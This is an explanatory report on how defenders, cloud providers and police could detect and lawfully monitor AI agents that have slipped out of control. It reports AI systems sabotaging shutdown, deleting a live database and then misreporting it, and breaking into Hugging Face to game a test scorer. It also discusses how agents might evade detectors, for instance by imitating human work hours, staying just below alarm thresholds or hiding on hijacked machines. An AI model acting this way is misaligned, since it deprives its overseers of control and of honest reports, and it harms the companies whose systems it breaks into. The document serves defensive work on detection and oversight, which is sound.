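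An AI might also be able to wait a long time on other people's machines. The Conficker worm, which began spreading in 2008, was still on hundreds of thousands of computers more than a decade later, and their owners paid for the electricity and repairs. An AI model needs much more memory and processing power than Conficker, but that may not protect defenders for long. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports tests in which models copied themselves to other machines, and two of the smaller ones could fit on a high-end home graphics card. It adds that the most capable models may need specialised equipment, and that current systems may have no lasting motive to replicate.

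The usual argument for watching the physical world is that an AI can't stay independent for long without hardware and maintenance. Meta reported in 2024 that while it trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100 GPUs, faulty GPUs caused 148 interruptions in 54 days and the GPUs' memory caused another 72. At the same rate, a cluster of 16 would have about three such faults every two years. An AI with its own cluster would therefore eventually need a technician or replacement parts. But some faults need only a restart, and the AI might keep working after losing a chip, so a defender could wait many months for an invoice to appear.

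This reply shows that somebody has to look after the hardware, but not that the AI has to arrange it. If an AI were hidden on a company's servers, the company's technicians would already be maintaining them, and every repair would appear in the records as normal business. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) makes a similar distinction about finding a rogue AI's hardware. It says that governments might easily find and switch off the data centres if the AI had spread to only a few, but that tracking down every copy on home computers or a botnet could be effectively impossible if there were many.

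Physical records are therefore more useful for catching an AI that is trying to become independent than one that is hiding or attacking from borrowed machines. Catching it at that stage could matter a great deal. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues that sanctions, legal liability and even military force may lose their effect once an uncontrolled AI can replicate and secure its own computing or energy.

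An AI may not always need human workers to act in the physical world. Cotra (2026) writes in *Self-sufficient AI* that an AI population able to survive and grow indefinitely without people could plausibly exist within five to ten years. It would have to run power stations, chip factories and repairs as well as computers. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra debates this with Lee, a journalist who writes about AI and thinks it might never happen. They discuss the limits of today's humanoid robots and the practical knowledge that workers never write down. If Lee is right, an AI will still need people to keep it running, and police can find and interview them, but if Cotra is right, investigators may increasingly have to look for the same repairs in robots' maintenance logs.

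## Choosing indicators and setting alarm thresholds

Invoices, prompts, payments and network traffic may contain evidence of an AI adversary, but most of them record ordinary business. When a parcel shop owner reports a regular customer, the police have to decide whether to spend an hour on the report, carry out a raid or do nothing. They can make these decisions more consistently if they choose beforehand which observations to look for and how much evidence each response requires.

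### Indications and warning

Intelligence agencies choose indicators using a method called indications and warning. It developed in the United States early in the Cold War, when analysts wanted early warning of missile launches, troop deployments and build-ups of military equipment. Analysts list what an enemy would probably do before attacking, watch for those actions, and plan responses in advance. An item on the list is an indicator, and evidence that it is happening is an indication. For example, "the enemy cancels soldiers' leave" is an indicator, and an intercepted order cancelling leave is an indication.

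*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, applied the method to AI. It proposed seven indicators, drawing mainly on four closed meetings of AI companies, researchers and policy experts in 2025. The last column of the table is inferred from the indicators' definitions.

| Indicator | Meaning | Who might see it first |
|---|---|---|
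| Scheming | Pursuing hidden goals while appearing to cooperate | The developer, in the model's written reasoning |
| Manipulation | Exploiting vulnerable people or weak supervision | The people it talks to |
| Deception | Creating false beliefs by lying or leaving things out | An operator who checks its account against the logs |
| Self-preserving behaviour | Avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement | An operator who tries to stop it |
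| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Getting access, tools or help beyond what it is allowed | Network and cloud companies, or a victim |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Competently pursuing a wrong goal that looked right in training | A customer who uses it in a new setting |
| Model and behaviour drift | Becoming gradually less safe with use or updates | Anyone with records over a long period |

Only somebody who runs or supervises the AI would be able to see most of these. Police and cloud companies would have their best chance with unauthorised resource acquisition. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues suggest detecting it through unusual API calls, unexpected connections, odd requests for permissions and data being copied out.

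Some of the behaviours are also too common in tests to identify a particular AI adversary. In one set of experiments the paper describes, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials. That result should worry a developer, but it doesn't help an investigator work out which of the model's many users has lost control of it.

The paper also proposes a scale for the overall level of risk, modelled on systems such as Britain's terrorism threat levels.

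| Level | Main conditions |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications anywhere |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies finding the same indicator |
| 3, high | A consistent pattern across incidents in real use, or two or more indicators in one system |
| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
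| 5, emergency | Controls fundamentally broken, corrections ineffective, large-scale harm |

The scale is hard to apply to a single incident because the paper joins many of the conditions with "and/or". In 2025 a coding assistant deleted a company's live database, created more than 4,000 fake user records and wrongly said the data could not be restored. As an isolated incident, this belongs at Level 2. But Tkeshelashvili and colleagues associate the behaviour with deception, self-preservation and scheming, and three indicators in one case meet a condition for Level 4.

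The Hugging Face break-in is just as hard to classify. It began in a controlled test, which suggests Level 1, but the agents attacked a real company, which looks more like Level 2. They also combined unauthorised access with attempts to deceive a scorer, which would fit Level 3. The Decoder mentions dozens of other incidents, which makes it harder to call this one "isolated", though incidents during tests may not count as real use.

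Tkeshelashvili and colleagues took no position on the current level. They also warned that loss of control could happen in unforeseen ways, that an AI system might already be in wide use by Level 4, and that it could act faster than people can respond. The scale may help a government decide how many people to put on alert, but a cloud company can't use it to decide whether to suspend Ostrel.

Indicators can also rate AI models. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores models on 13 aspects of behaviour and ability in three groups: misaligned motive, ability to cause harm, and evasion of monitoring. The three group scores are multiplied, so a model needs a high score in every group to get a high overall score. Across 13 models, the overall score had a correlation of 0.84 with how often each model completed a harmful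 task undetected in simulations. For individual models in individual scenarios, the correlation was 0.57. The researchers built the scenarios from the same 13 aspects, which probably made the score look more predictive than it would be elsewhere. A provider could use the score to decide which models to monitor most closely, but would still have to find the few dangerous accounts among all those using a model.

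### Twelve traces and their ratings

Bollinger and colleagues list 12 traces that outsiders might look for. They rate each one for feasibility (how reliably an analyst could detect it with current open-source methods) and value (how much the analyst would learn from it). The feasibility rating allows for the chance that an AI could hide or imitate the trace.

| Trace | Feasibility | Value |
|---|---|---|
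| Users' transcripts of an AI disobeying, manipulating or pursuing its own goals | High | High |
| Far more work than a task needs, or great skill spent on a trivial goal | High | High |
| Network traffic to inference providers | Medium | High |
| Plausible explanations that hide how much an AI is doing | Medium | High |
| Unexpected outside connections, or copies on other computers | Low; high with regulatory access | High |
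| Purchasing, budget and regulatory records that show an institution drifting | High | Medium |
| Public code changes, leaked keys and vulnerable software components | High | Medium |
| Reports in AI incident databases | High | Medium |
| Information about suppliers' security and software | Medium | Medium |
| Habits in setting up infrastructure, such as a favourite cloud company | Medium | Medium |
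| Decisions that no human attacker would be likely to make | Medium | Medium |
| Continuous or inhumanly fast activity | Medium | Low |

The ratings are the researchers' judgements, which they had no confirmed case to test against. They interviewed 14 experts, but only three about behaviour: a cybersecurity professional, a researcher who models threats and an AI safety researcher. The study rates the feasibility of using timing as medium in the main table but low in the chapter on behaviour, and its top three priorities differ between the summary and the final synthesis.

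All three behaviour experts thought that an AI's output is a better clue than the timing of its work. Security teams have long looked for machine-like timing, and attackers responded by adding random delays. An AI could also imitate human hours, though one expert thought it might not need to, because an agent with no deadline could do a large job step by step at an ordinary pace. Elsewhere in the study, interviewees cited an agent that was active on a code-sharing site for 56 hours without a break. No person could do that, but somebody could tell the next agent to take breaks.

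Human attackers have limited time and energy, so they tend to do only what they need to. For example, the cybersecurity professional said a person might disguise one function and rename a few variables, while an AI might disguise the whole program as thoroughly as a state agency would. The experts also thought it suspicious when an attacker used state-level skill to achieve something trivial.

This reasoning compares AI attackers with human ones, but most accounts at a cloud company belong to neither. Harmless coding agents also rewrite whole programs when asked for a small change. Excessive thoroughness may therefore be good evidence that a known attacker is an AI, but poor evidence that a busy account belongs to an attacker.

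An indicator can also look more useful than it is because nobody has checked whether human attackers do the same thing. One of Bollinger and colleagues' interviewees thought a rogue agent would probably repair the flaw it had used to break into a computer, to keep other attackers out. Bollinger and colleagues write that this has no direct equivalent in human attacks. But in January 2020 the security company FireEye described attackers who used a flaw to break into Citrix network equipment and then blocked their rivals from using it.

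### Comparing the ratings with the 2026 incidents

The 2026 incidents came to light after the study appeared, so they offer a small test of its ratings. The Hugging Face break-in certainly showed excessive effort. According to Wijk and colleagues, the hundreds of agents involved had a general way to produce the right answers to their test within four hours. They then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept those answers, and broke into the company as part of that effort, because they believed the scorer would check how they had found them. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI had not actually implemented this check.

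No published account describes effort out of proportion to an attacker's goal as the first clue. An investigator has to know the goal before noticing the disproportion. Hugging Face could see a skilled intruder in valuable systems, but it had no way to know that the intruder only wanted a better test score. This trace is therefore probably harder for outsiders to detect than its rating suggests.

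Timing and volume were more useful than the experts expected. They helped investigators recognise that software was behind both the Hugging Face break-in and the posts on the German wiki, but they didn't show that an AI was out of control.

Unexpected network activity gave the best early warning. It triggered all three alerts that OpenAI's monitoring tools raised in June and July. OpenAI could see this activity because it owned the network, which fits the study's claim that such traces are much easier to detect with privileged access.

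The incidents did not test some of the highly rated traces. The agents ran on the computers of their developer, OpenAI, so watching traffic to inference providers would not have distinguished them from OpenAI's other work. They also had no ordinary users to post transcripts. Habits did better than their medium rating once investigators had an example to work from, since volunteers followed repeated names and phrases from the German wiki to other sites.

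OpenAI's alerts would have worked equally well against a human intruder. A software engineer interviewed by Bollinger and colleagues had recommended monitoring agents this way, as if they were people, instead of searching for special signs of AI. The incidents support that advice for break-ins, but it would help less with Ostrel, which pays for its computers and hasn't broken into anything.

### Likelihood ratios and false alarms

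Ratings such as "high" and "medium" don't tell a defender how many alarms to expect. A likelihood ratio is more useful. It is the chance of seeing an observation if an AI adversary is responsible, divided by the chance of seeing it if not. To update the odds that an account belongs to an adversary, the defender multiplies them by this ratio:

odds after the observation = odds before × likelihood ratio

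Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts and AI adversaries run 20 of them. The odds that a randomly chosen account is run by an adversary are about 1 to 500,000. The provider's detector catches 90% of adversary accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones, so its likelihood ratio is 900. It will flag 18 adversary accounts and about 10,000 harmless ones. Although the detector is very accurate, only about one alarm in 560 will be real.

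The provider then runs a second test on the flagged accounts. This test catches 80% of adversaries and wrongly flags 1% of harmless accounts, for a likelihood ratio of 80. If the two tests make their mistakes independently, about 14 adversaries and 100 harmless accounts will remain flagged.

Independence is a strong assumption. If the first test flags activity at all hours and the second flags unusually heavy use of code, a company's overnight software checks may trigger both. If 30% of the first test's false alarms also trigger the second, about 3,000 harmless accounts remain flagged, and the second test's likelihood ratio falls from 80 to about 2.7.

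| Stage | Adversaries | Harmless accounts | Share that are adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 20 | About 10 million | 1 in 500,000 |
| After the first test | 18 | About 10,000 | 1 in 560 |
| After an independent second test | About 14 | About 100 | 1 in 8 |
| After an overlapping second test | About 14 | About 3,000 | 1 in 210 |

The second test should therefore be one that customers running ordinary automation can easily pass. For example, the provider could ask the customer to explain what the account is for and have a named employee confirm it. Most businesses could do this in a few minutes. An AI with a hired director might also pass, but the provider would then have a person to interview.

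Nobody knows how many AI adversaries a real provider has. The provider can still estimate how many alarms it will have to review by trying the detector on ordinary traffic, because nearly all its accounts are harmless. With two adversaries instead of 20, the first test would still produce about 10,000 false alarms. The detection rate is much harder to measure, because the provider has few or no real adversaries to try the detector on.

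The same detector would do far better where adversaries were more common. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI's July experiments launched tens of thousands of agents, and that about 700 of them, or at least one in about 140, joined the attack on Hugging Face. If a detector with a likelihood ratio of 900 had monitored those agents, about 86% of its alarms would have been correct. This is a strong argument for monitoring agents inside AI companies before trying to find them on the open internet.

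### More harmless agents

As more people use AI agents for ordinary work, a detector can get worse even if nobody changes it. Suppose people run 9 million of the provider's accounts and harmless agents run 1 million, and the detector wrongly flags 1% of the agents but none of the people. That produces the 10,000 false alarms in the example. If customers hand another 4 million accounts to agents, false alarms rise to 50,000. The likelihood ratio falls from 900 to 180, and only about one alarm in 2,800 is real.

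The number of adversaries may grow as well. If it also rose fivefold, to 100, about one alarm in 560 would be real, as before. But the provider would have five times as many alarms to check and would miss ten adversaries instead of two.

The provider could adjust by comparing each agent with others that do similar work. Running code all night is strange for an account that usually writes marketing emails but normal for one that tests software. The comparison works only if the provider knows what each account is supposed to do, and an adversary might choose a description that fits its behaviour. Some indicators should be more reliable because ordinary agents have little reason to trigger them. Mittelsteadt and colleagues, for example, recommend using decoy systems to attract autonomous attackers. Search engines and security researchers might visit a decoy too, but a marketing agent has no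 reason to break into one.

### Matching the threshold to the response

How sure a defender needs to be depends on the response. Let C be the loss from responding to a harmless account, and B the benefit of responding to an adversary's. If p is the probability that the account belongs to an adversary, the response is worthwhile when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C, which means p must be above a threshold of C/(B + C). The amounts in the table are invented to show how much this threshold can vary.

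| Response | Cost if harmless | Benefit if an adversary | Respond when the probability is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save the account's logs | £2 | £100,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
| Have an analyst review it | £200 | £500,000 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Suspend it | £50,000 | £1 million | 1 in 21 |

In the provider's case, failing the first test would justify saving an account's logs and having an analyst review it, but not suspending it. Failing a second, independent test would justify suspension, because one in eight of the accounts that fail both is a true positive. If the tests overlap, the figure is one in 210, and suspension would do more harm than good.

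Staff time limits how many accounts the provider can review. At two hours each, 10,000 reviews would keep about 12 people busy for a year. A provider with three analysts would have to start with the most suspicious accounts and leave most of the others. It could still save the logs for all of them, so that investigators could read them if better evidence turned up after the normal deletion date.

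The formula becomes harder to use when the possible harm is catastrophic. If B is large enough, almost any suspicion seems to justify suspending an account. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues argue that even a 5% chance of the worst case should make loss of control a national security priority. That is a good reason to pay for monitoring, but it doesn't mean any particular alarm has a 5% chance of being real. Suspending 10,000 business accounts at once could interrupt services that hospitals and banks depend on, and customers might move to a provider that monitored less.

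OpenAI's response to the port sweep in June shows why the burden of responding matters. Suppose 1% of hacking tests lead to a real break-in, and a port sweep occurs in half of those tests and in 5% of the others. The likelihood ratio is 10, so a sweep raises the probability of a break-in to about 9%. Pausing the test would still be the better choice, even though about ten out of 11 tests with a sweep would be harmless, because a pause takes only some time and computing, while a break-in can be very expensive.

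### When an indicator stops working

A month without alarms may mean there were no adversaries or that the detector missed them. To find out which, the defender can plant harmless test agents that behave like an adversary and count how many the detector catches. Bollinger and colleagues recommend controlled exercises of this kind. If a detector that should catch 90% finds only 12 of 20 planted agents, something has almost certainly changed, because the chance of doing that badly by luck is about 0.04%. A good result is less conclusive, since the testers may not have imagined what a real adversary would do.

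Defenders can also check their indicators against real cases. Whenever a victim, worker or volunteer reports an AI that an indicator should have caught, the defender should count it as a miss and find out why. If the detector had the right records and scored the AI as normal, the threshold or the indicator may need to change.

Account scores too low to trigger an alarm can also be informative. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect attackers' agents to stay below the thresholds of anomaly detectors and blend in with legitimate agents. Banks look for customers who split their cash into deposits just under $10,000 to avoid being reported. Similarly, if an unusual number of accounts begin to score just below a detector's threshold, someone may have worked out where it is.

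A sudden change in the number of alarms also needs an explanation. A rise might follow the launch of a popular new agent, and a fall might mean a supplier has stopped sending its logs. One security engineer told Bollinger and colleagues that people increasingly keep AI-modified code out of public projects because they don't trust it enough to put their names on it. An analyst who saw fewer signs of agents in public code could therefore wrongly conclude that agents had become less active.

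The records may become unreliable, as some of the agents' transcripts did during the Hugging Face break-in. Comparing a sample of transcripts with network logs, which the agents would have to falsify separately, could reveal this. The defender should also keep measuring what share of the first test's false alarms the second test repeats. If that share rises from 1% towards 30%, the second test no longer adds much.

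A weakened indicator may still be worth keeping to trigger cheaper responses. If agents learn to take breaks as people do, for example, round-the-clock activity will reveal only the careless adversaries, and those will be harder to distinguish from the growing number of harmless agents that also run without breaks. An alarm based on timing might then no longer justify an analyst's review, but it could still justify spending £2 to save the logs.

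## Establishing who may lawfully watch, and whom

A provider can save an account's logs for a few pounds, but the police or an intelligence agency usually need legal authority to read them. Some of the conditions that American surveillance laws attach to that authority concern a person, such as who the target is, where they live or whom they work for. Laws whose conditions concern a crime, an account or a computer are much easier to use against an AI adversary.

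### Foreign powers and their agents

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) governs most intelligence interception inside the United States. Under its main procedure, Title I, a special court must find probable cause that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that an application can describe a target whose identity is unknown. The application must still show that the target is a foreign power or its agent and is using the places or facilities the government wants to watch.

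Under FISA, a "person" is any individual or any "group, entity, association, corporation, or foreign power" (U.S. Code, *Definitions*). A government lawyer could argue that an AI is an "entity", a word the statute leaves undefined. A judge might reply that the neighbouring words all describe people or organisations of people, so "entity" should have a similar meaning.

Even if the lawyer won that argument, the AI would also have to be a foreign power or its agent. Foreign powers include governments, foreign political organisations and groups engaged in international terrorism. An agent generally has to act for one of them, but an AI adversary has no human directing it. The main exception is a non-American who "engages in the international proliferation of weapons of mass destruction", with or without a government's backing. An AI that trafficked in dangerous pathogens might therefore qualify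 if it counted as a person, but one that stole computing power would not.

Congress once closed a similar gap for humans. Before the September 2001 attacks, FBI agents wanted to search the belongings of Zacarias Moussaoui, a suspected extremist, but officials doubted they could link him to a foreign power. In 2004 Congress added a "lone wolf" clause for foreign terrorists with no known backers. Officials repeatedly told Congress that they had never used it. The clause lapsed in 2020, and the U.S. Code now marks it "Omitted".

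An AI built in America isn't a "United States person" either, because that term covers citizens, permanent residents, and certain associations and corporations. But a company the AI uses could be one. Ostrel Ltd is British, but if its director had registered it in Delaware, it would be a US person, and agencies would have to follow stricter rules on information about it.

### Section 702 after its repeal

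Section 702, which Congress added to FISA in 2008, let agencies collect the communications of non-Americans abroad from US companies without a court order for each target. The court instead approved the programme's rules once a year. Agencies use selectors to pick out a target's communications. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

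The section was due to expire on 20 April 2026. Congress extended it by ten days and then by another 45 (The Washington Times, 2026). The House refused a further extension on 11 June, and the section lapsed the next day. Collection has continued because in March the court approved a certification that runs until 17 March 2027. After that, agencies will generally need a Title I order for each target unless Congress acts.

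In November, Sledge (2026) reported in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that the senior Democrats on both intelligence committees wanted to renew the surveillance powers by the end of the year. Senator Ron Wyden and other privacy advocates opposed renewal without major reforms. As of 18 November, negotiators had not settled whether to include the renewal in the annual defence bill.

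Even if Section 702 is renewed, it would not fit an AI, because the target has to be a non-US person whom the agency reasonably believes to be outside the United States. House Intelligence Committee Democrats, arguing for the law, describe the targets as spies, terrorists, weapons proliferators, cartel leaders and hackers. An agency interested in an AI would probably have to target a person or company connected to it. Ostrel would meet the definition of a non-US person, since it is a foreign corporation and FISA counts corporations as persons.

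The agency must also be seeking foreign intelligence information, which the law defines mostly in terms of foreign powers, their agents or foreign territory. In 2024 Congress expanded the definition to include the international trade in synthetic drugs, whether or not a foreign power is behind it. Congress could add uncontrolled AI systems in the same way, but agencies would still need a person to target.

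The 2024 law also widened the range of companies that must help to include many businesses with access to equipment that carries or stores communications. Goitein (2026), of the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Senate that the government could now compel "a dizzying range of U.S. companies and organizations". The law could cover a data centre where an AI is running, but also businesses that have nothing to do with AI.

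### Executive Order 12333

For collection outside the United States, agencies rely largely on Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981. It permits them to collect communications in bulk without identifying a specific target, and Just Security points out that no court supervises this collection. An agency could therefore collect the traffic of a foreign data centre before it knew whether an AI adversary was there.

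The order still defines foreign intelligence as information about foreign governments, organisations, persons and international terrorists. An analyst who searched the collected traffic for an AI would have to connect the search to one of these. That would often be easy, because a foreign organisation usually owns the servers, but harder if the AI ran on an American company's machines abroad.

Capturing an AI could also trigger intelligence rules on keeping and sharing personal data, which apply once an agency has "collected" the data. Feldman (2026) explains in *The Collection Fallacy* that, if not for guidance issued in 2024, an agency that acquired a commercial AI model could arguably have collected the vast amount of personal data used to train it. An agency that seized an AI adversary's weights might face the same argument, and the AI's notes and messages would contain information about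 real people.

### Live interception in criminal cases

Police normally need an order under the federal wiretap statute to intercept messages as they are sent. The U.S. Code's *Procedure for interception of wire, oral, or electronic communications* requires probable cause that "an individual is committing, has committed, or is about to commit" a listed offence. Police must also connect the offence to the phone line or account they want to intercept, and show that ordinary methods have failed, would probably fail or are too dangerous. An order lasts up to 30 days, though a judge can extend it.

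A wiretap application must identify the offender only "if known", so police can intercept the messages of an unidentified hacker. An AI is a harder case because the wiretap statute uses the word "individual". In 2022 a federal appeals court held that an AI could not be an inventor, because patent law requires an "individual" and that word ordinarily means a human being. The ruling doesn't bind a judge reading the wiretap statute, but the same reasoning could easily apply.

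Police would then need a human offender, and Ostrel's case may not have one. The three workers are innocent, and the business that started the agent has merely stopped supervising it. *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), from the law firm Alston & Bird, warns that existing laws may still apply to companies that deploy or oversee risky AI tools. But a company can be liable for carelessness even if no individual has committed a crime for which the law allows a wiretap.

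Better evidence could therefore weaken the application. If police had obtained an order while they suspected a person of the Hugging Face break-in, they might have struggled to extend it after learning that nobody had directed the agents.

The general ban on interception doesn't have the same limit. It covers electronic communications, which the law defines broadly enough to include data passing between machines. Police could break the law by intercepting an AI's traffic without authority, even if no human wrote any of it.

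The statute also lets police follow a suspect who keeps switching phones or accounts, without specifying each one in advance. That would be very useful against an AI, but the application must identify the person. The order applies only while it is reasonable to presume that this person is or was "reasonably proximate to the instrument" in use, and an AI has no body that could be near a phone.

Police can avoid these problems in two ways. Federal law lets them monitor a conversation without an order if one party consents, so the parcel collector could let officers read messages from Ostrel as they arrive. The owner of a hacked computer can invite police to monitor a trespasser's communications on it. Hugging Face could have used this rule during the break-in. Ostrel's cloud company probably couldn't, because people who have a contract to use the computer don't count as trespassers.

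### Stored records

An investigator looking for an AI will often learn more from stored prompts and bills than from live traffic, and the law makes these easier to obtain. The U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records* applies to companies that provide communications, storage or computer processing. It has several levels:

- **A subpoena** can obtain the customer's name and address, session times, network addresses and means of payment.
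- **A court order** can obtain other records, such as traffic logs, if police have "specific and articulable facts" showing that the records are relevant and material to a criminal investigation.
- **A warrant** is the usual way to obtain the contents of messages, and would be the safest way to obtain prompts.

None of these requires the suspect to be named or human. Police need evidence of a crime and a reason to think an account is connected with it. Lawyers could dispute whether every inference provider falls under this statute, but if one did not, police could still use an ordinary subpoena or search warrant.

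Police can also require a provider to preserve records before they have a court order, for 90 days and for another 90 if they ask again. In the earlier timetable for Ostrel's case, they reached the model provider on day 40, too late to get the first ten days of prompts. They had finished with Ostrel's bank on day 30, and its statements would list both model providers. If police sent each provider a preservation request that day, they could save the prompts back to day 0.

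The U.S. Code lets a provider hand over records without an order if the customer consents or if an emergency threatens death or serious injury. The business that started Ostrel's agent could consent for any account it opened itself. The emergency exception would apply to an AI that was about to disable a hospital's computers, but not to one that was quietly buying processing power.

### Searches of computers

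Search warrants work well against an AI because police can direct them at property. Under Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, a judge can issue a warrant for items that someone illegally possesses or designed for use in a crime. The warrant must identify "the person or property", so identifying a rack of servers is enough. Police would still need probable cause linking the servers to a crime.

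A remote search is harder to authorize, because a judge's authority normally stops at the edge of the court's district. The Congressional Research Service's *Digital Searches and Seizures* describes a case in which a judge refused a remote-search warrant because the government could not establish where the target was. Coppage's *The New Rule 41* explains that an amendment removed the district limit in December 2016 for cases where somebody has concealed the computer's location "through technological means", or where police are investigating a botnet that has damaged computers in five or more districts.

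An AI that copied itself onto hacked machines across the country could easily fit the botnet rule. Ostrel's rented cluster fits neither rule, but police don't need a remote search when they can serve an ordinary warrant on the cloud company. The amendment doesn't give American judges authority over computers in other countries.

Remote searches can also affect many people at once. Before the amendment, the FBI persuaded a judge in Virginia to let it send software to any computer that visited Playpen, a website for child abuse images. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objected that the FBI had searched computers in Arkansas, California and other states. Unlike Playpen's visitors, who were probably breaking the law, the owners of machines that an AI had hacked would be victims.

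### People whose rights are affected

The Fourth Amendment protects "the people" against unreasonable searches. An AI isn't one of the people, so it has no privacy rights of its own, even in its notes. But its accounts, servers and proxies usually involve people and companies that do have rights.

Ostrel's message history contains the workers' addresses and perhaps their identity documents. The agent's files may include the original business's customer lists. In 2018 the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant for a person's past phone locations. That rule protects the parcel collector even if the real target of the investigation is software. If the AI ran on a hacked laptop, a search could expose the owner's photographs and medical letters.

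Investigators also can't assume that a suspicious account belongs to an AI. In the earlier false-alarm example, only about one alarm in 560 was real after the first test. If police treated the user of every flagged account as having no rights, they would be wrong about nearly all of them. They need to meet the legal standard for a human customer until they have evidence that an AI is using the account, and often afterwards, because the account still contains the customer's data.

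### Three versions of Ostrel's case

In the first scenario, an American company started the agent, which runs on servers in Virginia. Intelligence agencies would have little authority, because there is no foreign power and no foreign target abroad. The FBI could obtain nearly everything through subpoenas and warrants once it suspected a crime. It might not need them for some records, because the company would have good reason to consent. The hardest case would be an agent that had not yet broken any law, because police would have no crime to investigate.

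Now suppose the agent comes from a foreign company and runs on foreign servers. The NSA could collect its traffic overseas under the executive order. As long as Section 702 collection continues, an agency could also target the foreign company and get its communications from US providers, if the information counted as foreign intelligence. If the agent sent its prompts to an American model provider, the FBI could seek a warrant for them. Getting records from the foreign cloud company would normally require help from that country's authorities, which can take months.

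A provider has 14 days to challenge an American warrant for the contents of a customer's communications. It can do so if it believes both that the customer is a foreigner living abroad and that handing over the data risks breaking the law of a country that has a data-sharing agreement with the United States. The provider must preserve the data during the dispute but usually doesn't have to hand it over.

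If nobody knew where the agent came from, intelligence law would be difficult to use at first. Title I allows surveillance of an unnamed target but requires evidence of a foreign power, and Section 702 requires a reasonable belief that a foreign target is abroad. Criminal investigators could try to trace the agent from a victim's server or a payment. If the agent had hidden its computer's location, they could also seek a remote-search warrant.

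| Authority | American company and servers | Foreign company and servers | Unknown origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| FISA Title I | No, without a foreign power | Only with evidence of a foreign power | Only with evidence of a foreign power |
| Section 702 | No | Possibly, by targeting the company | Not until evidence points to a foreign target abroad |
| Executive Order 12333 | No | Yes, for collection abroad | Possibly, for traffic abroad |
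| Wiretap order | Only with a human offender, on the narrow reading | The same, and only within reach of a US court | Easier while police suspect a human |
| Stored records | Yes, with a suspected crime | Yes, from US providers | Yes, once police find a US provider |
| Remote search | If the location is hidden, or for a botnet | Doubtful for computers abroad | Yes, if the location is hidden |

The origin of the Hugging Face break-in was unclear for several days and then proved to be American. An agency that had guessed it was foreign could have collected information about an American company. Criminal process carries less of this risk, because it doesn't depend on the attacker's nationality.

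### Which agency would act

Five parts of the US government hold most of the relevant powers.

| Agency | What it can contribute | Where its authority stops |
|---|---|---|
| FBI | Investigates federal crimes and foreign spying; seeks warrants | Needs a suspected crime or national security threat |
| NSA | Intercepts foreign communications; protects military and intelligence systems | Cannot generally target people in the United States |
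| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Protects civilian federal networks; helps victims and shares warnings | Cannot make arrests or wiretap suspects |
| Commerce Department | Controls chip exports; tests AI models | Does not monitor customers' running agents |
| Treasury Department | Receives reports of suspicious payments; imposes sanctions | Sees money but not prompts or computing |

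Treasury has already had trouble imposing sanctions on software that has no owner. In 2022 it sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that obscures the origin of cryptocurrency. Part of it consisted of programs on a blockchain that nobody could alter or switch off. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that these programs were not "property" that Treasury could block, because nobody could own them. Ostrel's stablecoins don't raise this problem, because a company or person legally holds them.

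The agencies' AI work is also divided. According to Graves, the NSA has an AI security centre, the Pentagon tests AI, an intelligence research agency studies how models work, and NIST, which is part of Commerce, produces risk frameworks. She argues that none of them fully addresses whether an AI with legitimate access to an agency's secrets can still be trusted. That leaves institutional compromise, which may not involve any recognisable crime, only partly covered.

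Nobody is clearly responsible for deciding that an incident is a loss of control, either. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. The FBI could treat the same event as a crime, CISA as a network intrusion and Commerce as a failed safety test. Each would be partly right, but none would necessarily ask the two model providers to compare their logs.

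An AI that has no known owner and has harmed nobody yet could also be outside every agency's remit. The FBI might have no crime to investigate, the NSA no foreign target, and CISA no victim to help. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers, November 2025) proposed that a Commerce Department centre that tests AI models should lead the government's work on AI risks. Companies would then have somewhere to report such a system, but the centre would still need another agency to obtain a warrant.

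### Britain's broader definitions

Warrants under Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 depend less on who the target is. A targeted interception warrant can cover a person, an organisation or a single set of premises. A warrant to hack equipment can cover equipment in a particular place or used for a particular activity. British investigators could therefore seek a hacking warrant for the machines in Ostrel's industrial unit without deciding whether the AI is a person.

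Applicants would have to show that the warrant was necessary and proportionate for a purpose such as national security or preventing serious crime. The national security purpose can apply even if no foreign power is involved. A minister normally approves an intelligence agency's warrant, and then a judicial commissioner, who is a current or former senior judge, reviews it.

Parts of the Act are still written for human communication. The main purpose of a bulk interception warrant must concern communications that "individuals" outside the British Islands send or receive. Traffic between an AI and a rented server might not qualify, although an agency would usually have other reasons to intercept the same cable.

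Britain's flexibility also leaves more to the judgement of ministers and commissioners. Privacy International found that even when the British government regulates AI, it exempts intelligence agencies from many of the rules. The public would therefore struggle to tell whether an agency was using a warrant about an AI to collect information about people.

### Arguments over new powers

People who see a gap in American law can point to the wiretap statute. Suppose an AI is attacking power companies from an account it opened itself, and every person it has hired is innocent. Police may have overwhelming evidence of the attack and know which account to monitor, yet have no "individual" to put in the application. Emergency interception wouldn't solve this, because although officers can begin up to 48 hours before they apply for an order, they must already have grounds on which a judge could grant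 one.

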